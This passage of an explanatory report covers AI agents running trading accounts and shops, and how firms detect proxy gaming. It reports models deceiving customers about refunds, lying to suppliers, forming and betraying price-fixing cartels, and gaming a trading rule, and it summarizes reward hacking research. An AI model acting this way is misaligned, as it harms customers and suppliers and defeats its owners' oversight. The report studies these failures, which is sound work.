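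Fees were again a minor part of the loss. Under the formula in the prompt, the fee peaks at 1.75 cents for a contract priced at 50 cents, so fees on 2,077 contracts were at most $36, or a third of the loss. The rest came from trading at bad prices or holding contracts that ended up worthless.

The prompt included a detailed explanation of the fees and instructions to be conservative and trade only with a clear edge, but the model still sent 603 orders. This result comes from only one small model in four episodes, though, and more than half of the model's loss came from the bitcoin episode. The rule also made $64.10 of its $66.68 profit in that episode.

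### Agents that hold too much cash

Other agents trade too cautiously. Jake Nesler, a software engineer, taught Claude his approach to trading and gave it a simulated $100,000. It kept buying large, stable companies, and he repeatedly had to push it towards riskier trades. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* attributes this to the financial advice in the model's training data, most of which recommends caution. After Nesler's changes, the agent gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500, but at its lowest point it was down 22%.

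Li and colleagues built FINSABER to test how language-model strategies perform over longer periods. It uses two decades of data on more than 100 stocks, including some that later left the market, and charges a commission on each trade. One system, FinMem, had reportedly gained 61.8% on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues reran it over the same months, it gained 19.9% with GPT-4o mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. Over longer periods, the language-model strategies invested too cautiously in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

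*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, which tested six newer models once a week, also found too much caution in a rising market. On average, the agents kept 43% of their money in cash during the 2026 rally. No model gained more than 8.1% on average, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1%. But in the falling market of 2022, all six lost less than the fund on average because they held even more cash. The 2022 result conflicts with FINSABER's finding of excessive risk, perhaps because FINSABER tested older systems with different software.

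The newer agents still got the timing wrong in the 2020 crash. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% in late June, after most of the recovery.

In the same study, all five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy a stock with positive recent news, but the news score had almost no correlation with the stock's return over the following week. The models could plausibly have learned to favor such stocks from financial writing. In tests with two of the models, removing the headlines or attaching them to the wrong companies made no measurable difference to returns.

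### Why the agents overtrade

Overtrading means making trades whose expected gain is smaller than their cost. Holding a lot of cash doesn't prevent it, because an agent can trade a small part of its account far too often.

The models may have learned to act whenever someone asks for a decision. Their makers train them to complete tasks, and placing an order looks more like completing a task than holding again does. This would explain why the Kalshi agent traded heavily after a warning to be conservative. It would not explain Claude's 443 consecutive holds or the behaviour of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model that usually bought one stock in the weekly test and kept it. Any such disposition must vary greatly in strength between models, as the difference between 158 and 1,418 trades suggests.

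The software may also prompt the model too often. If a model makes a needless trade in response to 1% of prompts, prompting it every two and a half minutes, day and night, leads to almost six needless trades a day, compared with about one every two years if it is prompted weekly.

Software can also push a model more directly into acting. In a trial version of Alpha Arena, Nof1 allowed no more than three holds in a row. The reasoning text of its test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then issued a command to set a new trading plan, with a neutral explanation, and went back to holding. Nof1 calls this rule-gaming. The rule was poorly suited to profit because it penalized holding even when holding was the best choice.

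The third explanation is lack of skill. A model that mistakes noise for an opportunity will place orders that it wrongly predicts will be profitable. Azhang told Bloomberg that language models can't determine how much each of the many influences on a stock matters, and that they mistime trades, choose the wrong sizes and trade too often. This explanation also requires overconfidence, because an unskilled model that estimated its own ability correctly would have no reason to trade.

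In *RetailAgent*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured timing separately from the amount of stock held. They gave a model a stock's recent prices without its name, and the model repeatedly chose to hold the stock or stay out. They then compared the stock's returns while the model held it with its returns while the model stayed out. If a stock gains 0.1% an hour while the model holds it and 0.3% an hour while the model stays out, the model makes money despite bad timing.

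The effect of timing was persistently negative across several model families. Shuffling the order of an agent's decisions greatly reduced this effect, so it depended on when the agent bought and sold. Random choices would average about zero, so these models seem to follow a consistent rule that is often wrong over short periods. They may be reacting to price moves that later reverse.

Lack of skill best explains why the trades lose money, because the losses in Alpha Arena and on Kalshi were much larger than the fees. It is a weaker explanation for the number of trades. Frequent requests to the models probably account for much of that number, and there is less evidence that all models share a disposition to act.

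### How to test the explanations

A researcher could start by asking the same model for decisions every hour instead of every three minutes. If the model places an order on 2% of requests regardless of the market, its trades would drop from 9.6 a day to about one every two days. If it trades in response to prices, the number should fall much less.

Existing experiments suggest that more frequent requests lead to more trading, though not in proportion. In the cryptocurrency contest, Gemini traded on about 2% of some 10,000 requests, which came to 98 trades a week. The agents in the weekly test placed about two orders per request, or two a week. But the markets, models and prompts were all different, so this comparison can't replace an experiment that changes only the interval between requests.

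The researcher could next keep the interval but change the request so that the model needs to reply only when it has an order to place. If trading dropped sharply, the earlier wording was probably responsible, but if it continued, a tendency to act would be a more likely cause.

Changing the stated fee would test whether the model accounts for costs. Even a model with bad forecasts should trade less if it is told the fee is ten times higher. Arora and Malpani's prompt always stated the fees, so their results can't show whether stating them reduced trading. A precise rule may work better than general advice. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, an instruction to keep 30% in cash when markets were uncertain or falling cut the share that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points.

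The researcher could compare the agent's results before costs with the results of placing the same orders at random times. If the agent did no better, it had no timing skill, and trading less would reduce its losses without making it profitable.

### How firms and individuals use them

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that large firms such as JPMorgan Chase and the hedge fund Balyasny used language models in many areas but were reluctant to let them trade alone. Trading and investment firms used them to read news and draft memos but kept people involved in decisions to trade real money. An exception is Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund driven by language models. In the company's own benchmark, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. This figure measures accuracy, and Bloomberg doesn't give the fund's return.

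Individuals have been less cautious. By November 2026, thousands of agents were trading with their users' money, according to *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Polymarket, Kraken and other exchanges have made it easier for agents to place orders. The exchanges benefit when agents trade often, even if the users lose money.

The blog Flat Circle followed 11 public trading contests. At least one model made money in each contest, but the median model made money in only two. When many models compete in short contests, a few are likely to make money by chance.

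In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that combines reports from language models with a rule that buys stocks whose prices have recently risen. They report that an account using simulated money gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. The account fell 26.8% from its peak at one point and had a lower Sharpe ratio than the fund. It ran with the language models switched off and fixed rules in their place. Jia and colleagues later replayed the period with the models switched on and let one of them set the cash reserve. The model chose 5% on nearly every date, and a constant 5% reserve did about as well.

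Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, which would give them private research and faster execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects firms to keep quiet about any that work. The public record may therefore leave out the best agents, though no one can check how many profitable ones firms are hiding.

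## Language models running a shop

A language model that runs a shop has to deal with customers, who can ask it for lower prices. In Project Vend, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had a model run a shop. They instructed it to make a profit, but it lost money, partly because it gave customers what they asked for. In Andon Labs' simulated version of the business, later models made thousands of dollars, and some lied to suppliers and withheld refunds.

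### The first phase of Project Vend

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reprints part of the model's instructions. Under these instructions, the model owned a vending machine, had to generate profits by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

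The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office Slack. It could search the web. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as its wholesaler, though Claudius did not know this.

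Nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic, and many tried to make Claudius misbehave. One asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others did the same. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without research, so it priced some below cost. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave a few items away.

Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, which wipes out the profit on anything marked up by less than a third. For example, a drink that costs the shop $2.00 and normally sells for $2.50 would sell for about $1.88. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers were employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop using discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

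Claudius also passed up easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

The shop's net value fell over the month. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and then priced them below what it had paid.

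### Helpfulness as an unstated proxy

Anthropic suggested that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. An assistant normally serves the person typing. In a shop, that person is a customer who wants to pay less, and the owner isn't part of the conversation. If the model carried this habit into the shop, customer satisfaction acted as a second, unwritten objective. Satisfied customers come back, so satisfaction is a reasonable proxy for profit in most shops, but an agent can always raise it by charging too little.

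Missing tools and weak memory could explain many of the same mistakes. Claudius may have priced the cubes below cost because it never looked up the cost, and it may have returned to offering discounts because it lost track of its decision to stop. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, which benefited neither the customers nor the shop. Anthropic accepts that learning and memory were substantial problems.

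The Irn-Bru offer counts against the helpfulness explanation, because accepting it would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85. Claudius also kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff refrigerator next to it.

The cubes are weak evidence for or against the helpfulness explanation, because random pricing errors would also have lost money. Customers accept quotes that are too low and ignore those that are too high, which is the adverse selection that market makers face. The discounts are better evidence for the explanation, because Claudius was lowering prices it had already set, at a customer's request and for nothing in return.

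### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's follow-up to *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock. It also had software for keeping customer records, a browser for comparing prices, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared.

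Anthropic says required procedures were among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the prompt required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which earned a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, especially after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them. Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of the customer records from that of the other tools.

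An agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. It set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message it celebrated revenue at 208% of target and banned margins below 50%. Items sold and revenue are proxies like Zillow's count of homes, although a margin rule would limit the damage if the agents followed it.

After Seymour Cash became the shop's chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Because a shop loses the whole price on a refund, extra refunds can cost more than it saves on discounts. For example, if a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 a month, they cost it $300. With 80% fewer discounts and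 three times as many refunds, the cost rises to $340. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

This gives the helpfulness explanation some support. Better information largely fixed the pricing of ordinary requests, but the agents still gave in when customers pushed them. Seymour Cash was lenient even though its job was to be strict. Anthropic thinks it shared Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same underlying model.

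Other failures look more like gullibility or ignorance, and an agent with no tendency to please could make them too. Claudius believed an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

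Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same period, and its staff gradually tired of asking for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. A cleaner test would have suppliers press the same agent for higher prices. An agent that gives in to whoever is talking should overpay suppliers as readily as it undercharges customers, while one that keeps poor cost records should make mistakes even when nobody presses it.

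Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the first and second set-ups in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A shop and a café in 2026

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines at AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their revenue at more than $14,000.

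Andon Labs' next project was Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna manages two human employees. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reported that the shop had lost about $13,000 early on, and that Luna calculated the shop needed to make around $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day. When the local news site SFGate visited in September 2026, it found no customers and a business still losing money quickly.

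Luna also had trouble with memory. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder, because it had forgotten the policy it had written.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported that business boomed in the first two weeks, though strong sales do not necessarily mean profit. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the agents do better in simpler operations and that the café and shop are messier than vending machines.

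Petersson and his co-founder told Observer that they wanted to learn what agents can and cannot manage, so the shop can meet its owners' goal despite losing money.

### How Vending-Bench works

Andon Labs built its simulation, Vending-Bench, before Project Vend. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and handles complaints. The model is scored only on its final bank balance and is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximize it. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

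The original 2025 version mainly tested whether models could keep a business going. Every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Steel.dev, which catalogues such tests, notes that these failures did not clearly depend on whether the model had run out of room for its history. This suggests that the models were bad at finding and using their notes, so more storage alone might not have helped Claudius either.

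In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. Each knows that the others are AI systems but sees only human names.

The table gives results from both versions. Inc. reported the first two, and the rest come from TechFeed.

| Test | Model | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
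| Vending-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 (average of five runs) |
| Arena, 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 |
| Arena, 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 |
| Arena, 24 July | Kimi K3 | About $3,200 |

Opus 5 held the record in July 2026, with $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) report that figure as a result from the competitive contest, but GPT-5.6 Sol won that contest.

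### Misconduct by models told to maximize the balance

Andon Labs reads the messages and reasoning text from these runs as well as the scores. In February 2026, it found that Opus 4.6 had lied to customers about refunds. In one case, the model offered a customer $3.50 back and then decided not to pay. The model's review of the year listed avoiding refunds as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World, which quotes Andon Labs' findings.

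Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was buying from others too, and got a 40% price cut. In Arena, it recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism adds that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

The July contest went much the same way. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Suppose customers want 300 bottles and always choose the cheapest machine. If everyone charges $2.15, each model sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192.

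Opus 5 invented supplier quotes, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Anthropic had just said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models.

Some of these models were more dishonest than others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models, and showed none of their deception. Claude Fable 5, released soon afterwards, falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

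Fable 5 colluded even though its reasoning text in one run described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

### Whether the misconduct paid

Refusing refunds saved Opus 4.6 less than $1,000 by its own estimate, or at most about 13% of its average profit of $7,517. Most of its profit therefore came from other sources, though some of that may have depended on its lies to suppliers.

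Models that misbehave more do not consistently score higher. Opus 4.8 misbehaved less than its predecessors and scored lower, but Fable 5 misbehaved more than Opus 4.8 and finished behind it in Arena. Fable 5 also finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude. GPT-5.5 had already beaten Opus 4.7 without such tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That report relies on Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs' later results are consistent with it.

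A real firm would probably gain less from this conduct than the scores suggest, because the closing balance omits fines, lawsuits and lost trade that come after the year ends. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and these models put their agreements in emails. The trading agents that learned to collude without communicating would leave prosecutors much less evidence.

### Giving profit away and taking too much

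Claudius and the Vending-Bench models were all told to make money, but they failed their owners in opposite ways. Claudius gave up profit to please the customers it was talking to. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 kept money they owed to customers and deceived suppliers, and a firm that used them would be responsible for that conduct.

Opus 4.6 was also trained as a helpful assistant, so that training doesn't make a model yield to customers in every setting. The instruction to do whatever it takes is much stronger than the one Claudius had, and may have outweighed the training to be helpful. But the models were also about a year newer, and the customers were simulated people instead of colleagues trying to get free goods. Testing one model in the same shop under each set of instructions would show how much the wording matters.

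A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Andon Labs thinks this awareness explains many of its excuses. The model might treat real customers better, or worse if it behaves well in tests because it expects someone to check. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it, which suggests it did not regard everything in the simulation as harmless. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect.

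A better test would be to run the same model with the same instructions in one of Andon Labs' real machines, but staff would have to step in before the model cheated a customer or supplier.

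## How firms detect the divergence

Andon Labs read its agents' messages to find out how they made money. Most trading systems produce only prices and quantities, so a firm has to infer from those whether its proxy still tracks profit. The most useful test is whether increasing the proxy slightly from its level under the current policy would raise or lower profit.

### Testing a small change

The market maker with a volume target earns $12,000 a day at a half-spread of 8 cents and also at 4 cents, so the firm can't tell from profit alone which side of the best setting it is on. It can find out by cutting the half-spread by half a cent, because profit will rise if the half-spread was too wide and fall if it was too narrow.

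| Half-spread | Profit now | Extra volume after the cut | Profit after the cut | Change per added share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | $12,000 | 50,000 shares | $13,750 | +3.5 cents |
| 4 cents | $12,000 | 50,000 shares | $9,750 | −4.5 cents |

Past records can mislead a firm about how cutting its spread would affect profit. Suppose the market maker always quotes a 4-cent spread, and earns $18,000 on busy days, when it trades 900,000 shares, and $6,000 on quiet days, when it trades 300,000. Volume and profit are perfectly correlated, and each additional share seems to bring in 2 cents. But the extra volume on busy days came from more customers arriving while the spread stayed the same, so the firm can't use those records to predict the effect of a cut.

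To find that out, the firm can choose between 4 and 3.5 cents at random each day and compare the average profits. Busy days are then equally likely at either setting. eBay's advertising experiments used the same principle, but they turned ads off completely, so they measured the return on all the spending, not on the last dollar.

Noise again makes the difference hard to detect. With the daily standard deviation of $80,000 assumed earlier, the firm needs about 10,000 days at each setting to detect a difference of $2,250. A measure that leaves out most price movements on inventory might have a standard deviation of $4,000, and 25 days at each setting would be enough. A firm that suspects its quotes are already too narrow can test 4.5 cents instead of 3.5, and will earn $1,750 more on each test day if it is right.

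### Markout, shortfall and attribution

A markout compares the price of a trade with the middle price a short time later. Suppose the market maker buys at $49.94 when the middle price is $50.00, and ten seconds later the middle price is $49.91. The trade's markout is −3 cents under the definition in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, because the middle price fell 9 cents, more than the 6-cent half-spread. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) measures from the middle price before the trade, from the perspective of the trader who accepted the quote, so the same trade has a markout of +18 basis points (hundredths of a percent). A positive markout is good for the market maker under the first definition and bad under the second.

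Firms can detect adverse selection by averaging markouts over many trades. At a half-spread of 6 cents, with informed traders costing the market maker 1.5 cents a share, the average markout is 4.5 cents before fees. Cutting the half-spread to 5 cents should lower the average markout to 3.5 cents. If it falls to 3 cents, the cut has attracted more informed traders, who now cost the firm half a cent more per share than it assumed.

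A short markout interval misses information that reaches the price slowly, and a long one adds unrelated price movements. *Public Trader Identity* uses ten seconds as its benchmark but also checks intervals from half a second to five minutes. In one version, it subtracts the average markout of other traders in the same coin and minute to remove movements that affected everyone. Markouts don't show whether extra volume is genuine, so an exchange would still need tests for wash trading.

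Firms that execute large orders usually measure their performance by implementation shortfall, which André Perold introduced in 1988. It compares the actual result with that of an imaginary portfolio that traded the whole order at the price when the manager decided to trade. Suppose a fund decides to buy 100,000 shares at $50.00. It buys 80,000 at an average of $50.10, pays $1,000 in fees and gives up on the rest, and the price ends at $50.50. The imaginary portfolio gains $50,000 and the real one $31,000, so the shortfall is $19,000. Of this, $8,000 comes from paying higher prices, $1,000 from fees and $10,000 from the shares the fund never bought. An algorithm judged only on the average price of completed trades could improve its score by abandoning difficult orders, but the firm would detect this in the part of the shortfall that comes from unfilled orders.

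Profit attribution divides a day's profit or loss by source. The table compares two days for the market maker, one at its best half-spread and one after a volume target has pushed the half-spread to 3 cents.

| Source of profit | Half-spread of 6 cents | Half-spread of 3 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Spread earned | $24,000 | $21,000 |
| Price moves just after each trade | −$6,000 | −$10,500 |
| Fees | −$2,000 | −$3,500 |
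| Later price moves on inventory | −$10,000 | +$30,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | $37,000 |

The second day looks far better only because the price of the inventory happened to rise. Without the last line, profit fell from $16,000 to $7,000. The firm shouldn't ignore that line altogether, since a narrow quote may also leave it holding more inventory and taking more risk.

### When profit arrives late

A company that buys houses can't calculate a markout after ten seconds. It could instead leave the add-on out of a random tenth of its offers and track both groups until it has resold the houses. It should compare profit per request for an offer, because a higher offer changes which owners sell. In the earlier example with exact estimates, the buyer makes $2,400 per request without the add-on and loses $7,200 per request with it.

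Online platforms keep control groups of this kind for months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between a short experiment and a long one, but named exceptions, including changes to content quality, pricing and aggressive efforts to raise revenue in games. For example, Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. Such reversals may be more common than the experts think, because teams tend to stop experiments with very large effects early and few experiments run long enough to show a reversal.

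A firm that can't wait for the long-term outcome can try to predict it from early ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. Suppose a shop's records show that each order in a customer's first month predicts $20 more profit over the year, and each visit $2 more. A randomized change to its ads raises first-month orders by 0.1 per customer and visits by 0.5. The index rises by $3 per customer, which is the estimated effect on the year's profit.

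The estimate is valid under three conditions:

- The firm assigned the change at random, or in a way unrelated to the outcomes once it accounts for what it knew about each customer beforehand.
- The early measures capture every way in which the change affects profit. Once the firm knows them, knowing who received the change doesn't improve its prediction. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy.
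- The early measures predict profit in the experiment just as they did in the records, which they call comparability.

A discount can violate surrogacy because it raises first-month orders but lowers the margin on each, so the index can go up while the year's profit goes down. Athey and colleagues also give an example in which a firm has learned from informative ads that clicks predict purchases. A clickbait ad gets clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so the firm expects purchases that never happen. Adding time spent on the website should reduce this error.

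Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar failure as "metric gaming". If activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60, a team can raise 7-day activity by sending notifications every 7 days, without giving anyone a reason to stay. Hidden differences between customers can also make the records exaggerate the benefit of raising early use. For example, people with more free time may use a service more now and also keep using it longer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that, in such cases, a change can raise early use but reduce the number of customers who stay.

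Without long-term results from the experiment, no test of the data can show that the three conditions hold. A firm therefore has to run at least a few experiments to the end and compare the early estimates with the final results. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training programme in California. Data from the first six quarters gave nearly the same estimate of the programme's effect as the full nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller.

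The record in business is more mixed. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions based on a surrogate index with those based on two-month results at Netflix. The index would have approved only 65% of the changes that passed on the two-month results, though 79% of the changes it would have approved did pass. Sigerson and colleagues cite 95% agreement between two-week and two-month decisions at Netflix. This is consistent with the lower figures because most changes had no significant effect, and both methods would reject them.

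*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months, without an index, did not detectably improve on the firm's existing practice.

### Choosing between proxies

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, score a proxy by how well its measured effect in a new experiment should track the true effect on the long-term outcome:

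quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects).

Here ρ is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. The variances are for the proxy.

Suppose one month's profit has a ρ of 0.9 and a noise variance eight times the variance of its true effects. Its quality is 0.9/3, or 0.30. The number of orders has a ρ of 0.5, but its noise variance is 0.56 times the variance of its true effects, so its quality is 0.40. In an experiment with 100 times as many customers, the noise variances shrink by a factor of 100, and quality rises to 0.87 for profit and 0.50 for orders. The firm should therefore use orders in the small experiment and profit in the large one.

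Luck can distort estimates of ρ from past experiments because it affects both measures at once. A group that happens to contain many keen shoppers will have both high orders and high profit. Tripuraneni and colleagues correct for this with a statistical model of the noise. In their simulated example, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance, so the raw results would have a correlation of about 0.53. On 307 real experiments, their best combination of three proxies had an estimated quality of 0.302, compared with 0.258 for the best single proxy, so even a carefully chosen proxy can be a weak guide.

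When a proxy and profit favor different decisions, a firm can combine the two measures. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) describes a way to do this, with weights learned from past experiments. In simulations, the combination led to better decisions than either measure alone.

### How backtests mislead

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past data. When a firm backtests many strategies and keeps the best, regressional Goodhart applies, and the deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the winner's luck. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the formula, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014:

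DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR²/4)].

SR is the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio over T days, and Φ converts the result into a probability under the normal distribution. Skewness and kurtosis adjust for lopsided returns and extreme days. SR₀ is the Sharpe ratio that the best of N strategies would be expected to reach if none had any skill:

SR₀ = √V × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718N))],

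where V is the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratio.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 after one year of normally distributed daily returns. If it was the only strategy tested, SR₀ is zero and its score is 98%. If it was the best of 100, SR₀ is about 2.5, the ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce, and the score falls to 29%. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* ran 545 trials and had 139 test days, which put SR₀ at 0.26 a day, or a little over 4 a year, far above the ratio of any of its strategies.

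Trials are hard to count. A hundred variations on one idea are not 100 independent attempts, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimate of how many are independent. If the 100 strategies above amounted to only seven independent ones, the score would be 73%, still below the usual 95% threshold. Firms can also understate the count by forgetting tests they abandoned. More data helps, but slowly. According to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019), a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data for 99.9% confidence that its performance isn't noise, even before any correction for other trials.

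Leaving out trading costs can make a losing strategy look profitable. A strategy that gains 0.05% before costs on each of 500 trades a year appears to earn 25%, but it loses 5% if each trade costs 0.06%. Li and colleagues found that commissions weighed five to nine times as heavily on FinMem as on a rival agent, so omitting them would have inflated FinMem's results more than its rival's. A backtest may also use overly favorable assumptions about which orders are filled. In a simple model in *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection* (2024), every price move against the market maker comes with a trade at its old quote, so its new inventory has already lost value. A backtest that fills orders at random omits this loss.

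*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still produce materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs.

Language models add another problem to backtests because their training data may cover the test period. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites evidence that models can recall exact S&P 500 prices from their training period. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) notes that search tools can also expose a model to later information, especially when they return web pages edited after the test date.

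Testing only on dates after the model's training cutoff reduces the risk of memorization, but the published cutoff isn't fully reliable. Some models have given details of events after their published cutoff, while *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's knowledge can end months before it. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) argues that a drop in performance after the cutoff can't prove memorization on its own, because the market may have become harder to trade. It also warns that a model may still recognize the episode from other clues when company names are hidden.

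### Detecting reward hacking in trained agents

A backtest or a pilot with a weak agent can also miss problems that appear only when the agent improves. Pan and colleagues studied this with their nine misspecified rewards in simulations of traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and a video game. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. With five of the rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective. In four of these cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

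In the traffic task where average speed replaced commute time as the objective, small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck. An analyst extrapolating from the smaller networks' results would not have predicted this change.

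The count of five depends partly on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true objective. In the insulin task, the proxy rewarded networks for reducing the patient's health risk. Larger networks reduced it, but their treatment cost more, which is a failure only for a patient who puts total cost first.

They also tested whether a detector could identify bad policies without seeing the true reward, by comparing a new policy's choices with those of a trusted policy in the same situations. The table gives the probability that a detector scored a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50% is no better than chance. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two measures of how much the two policies' choices differ.

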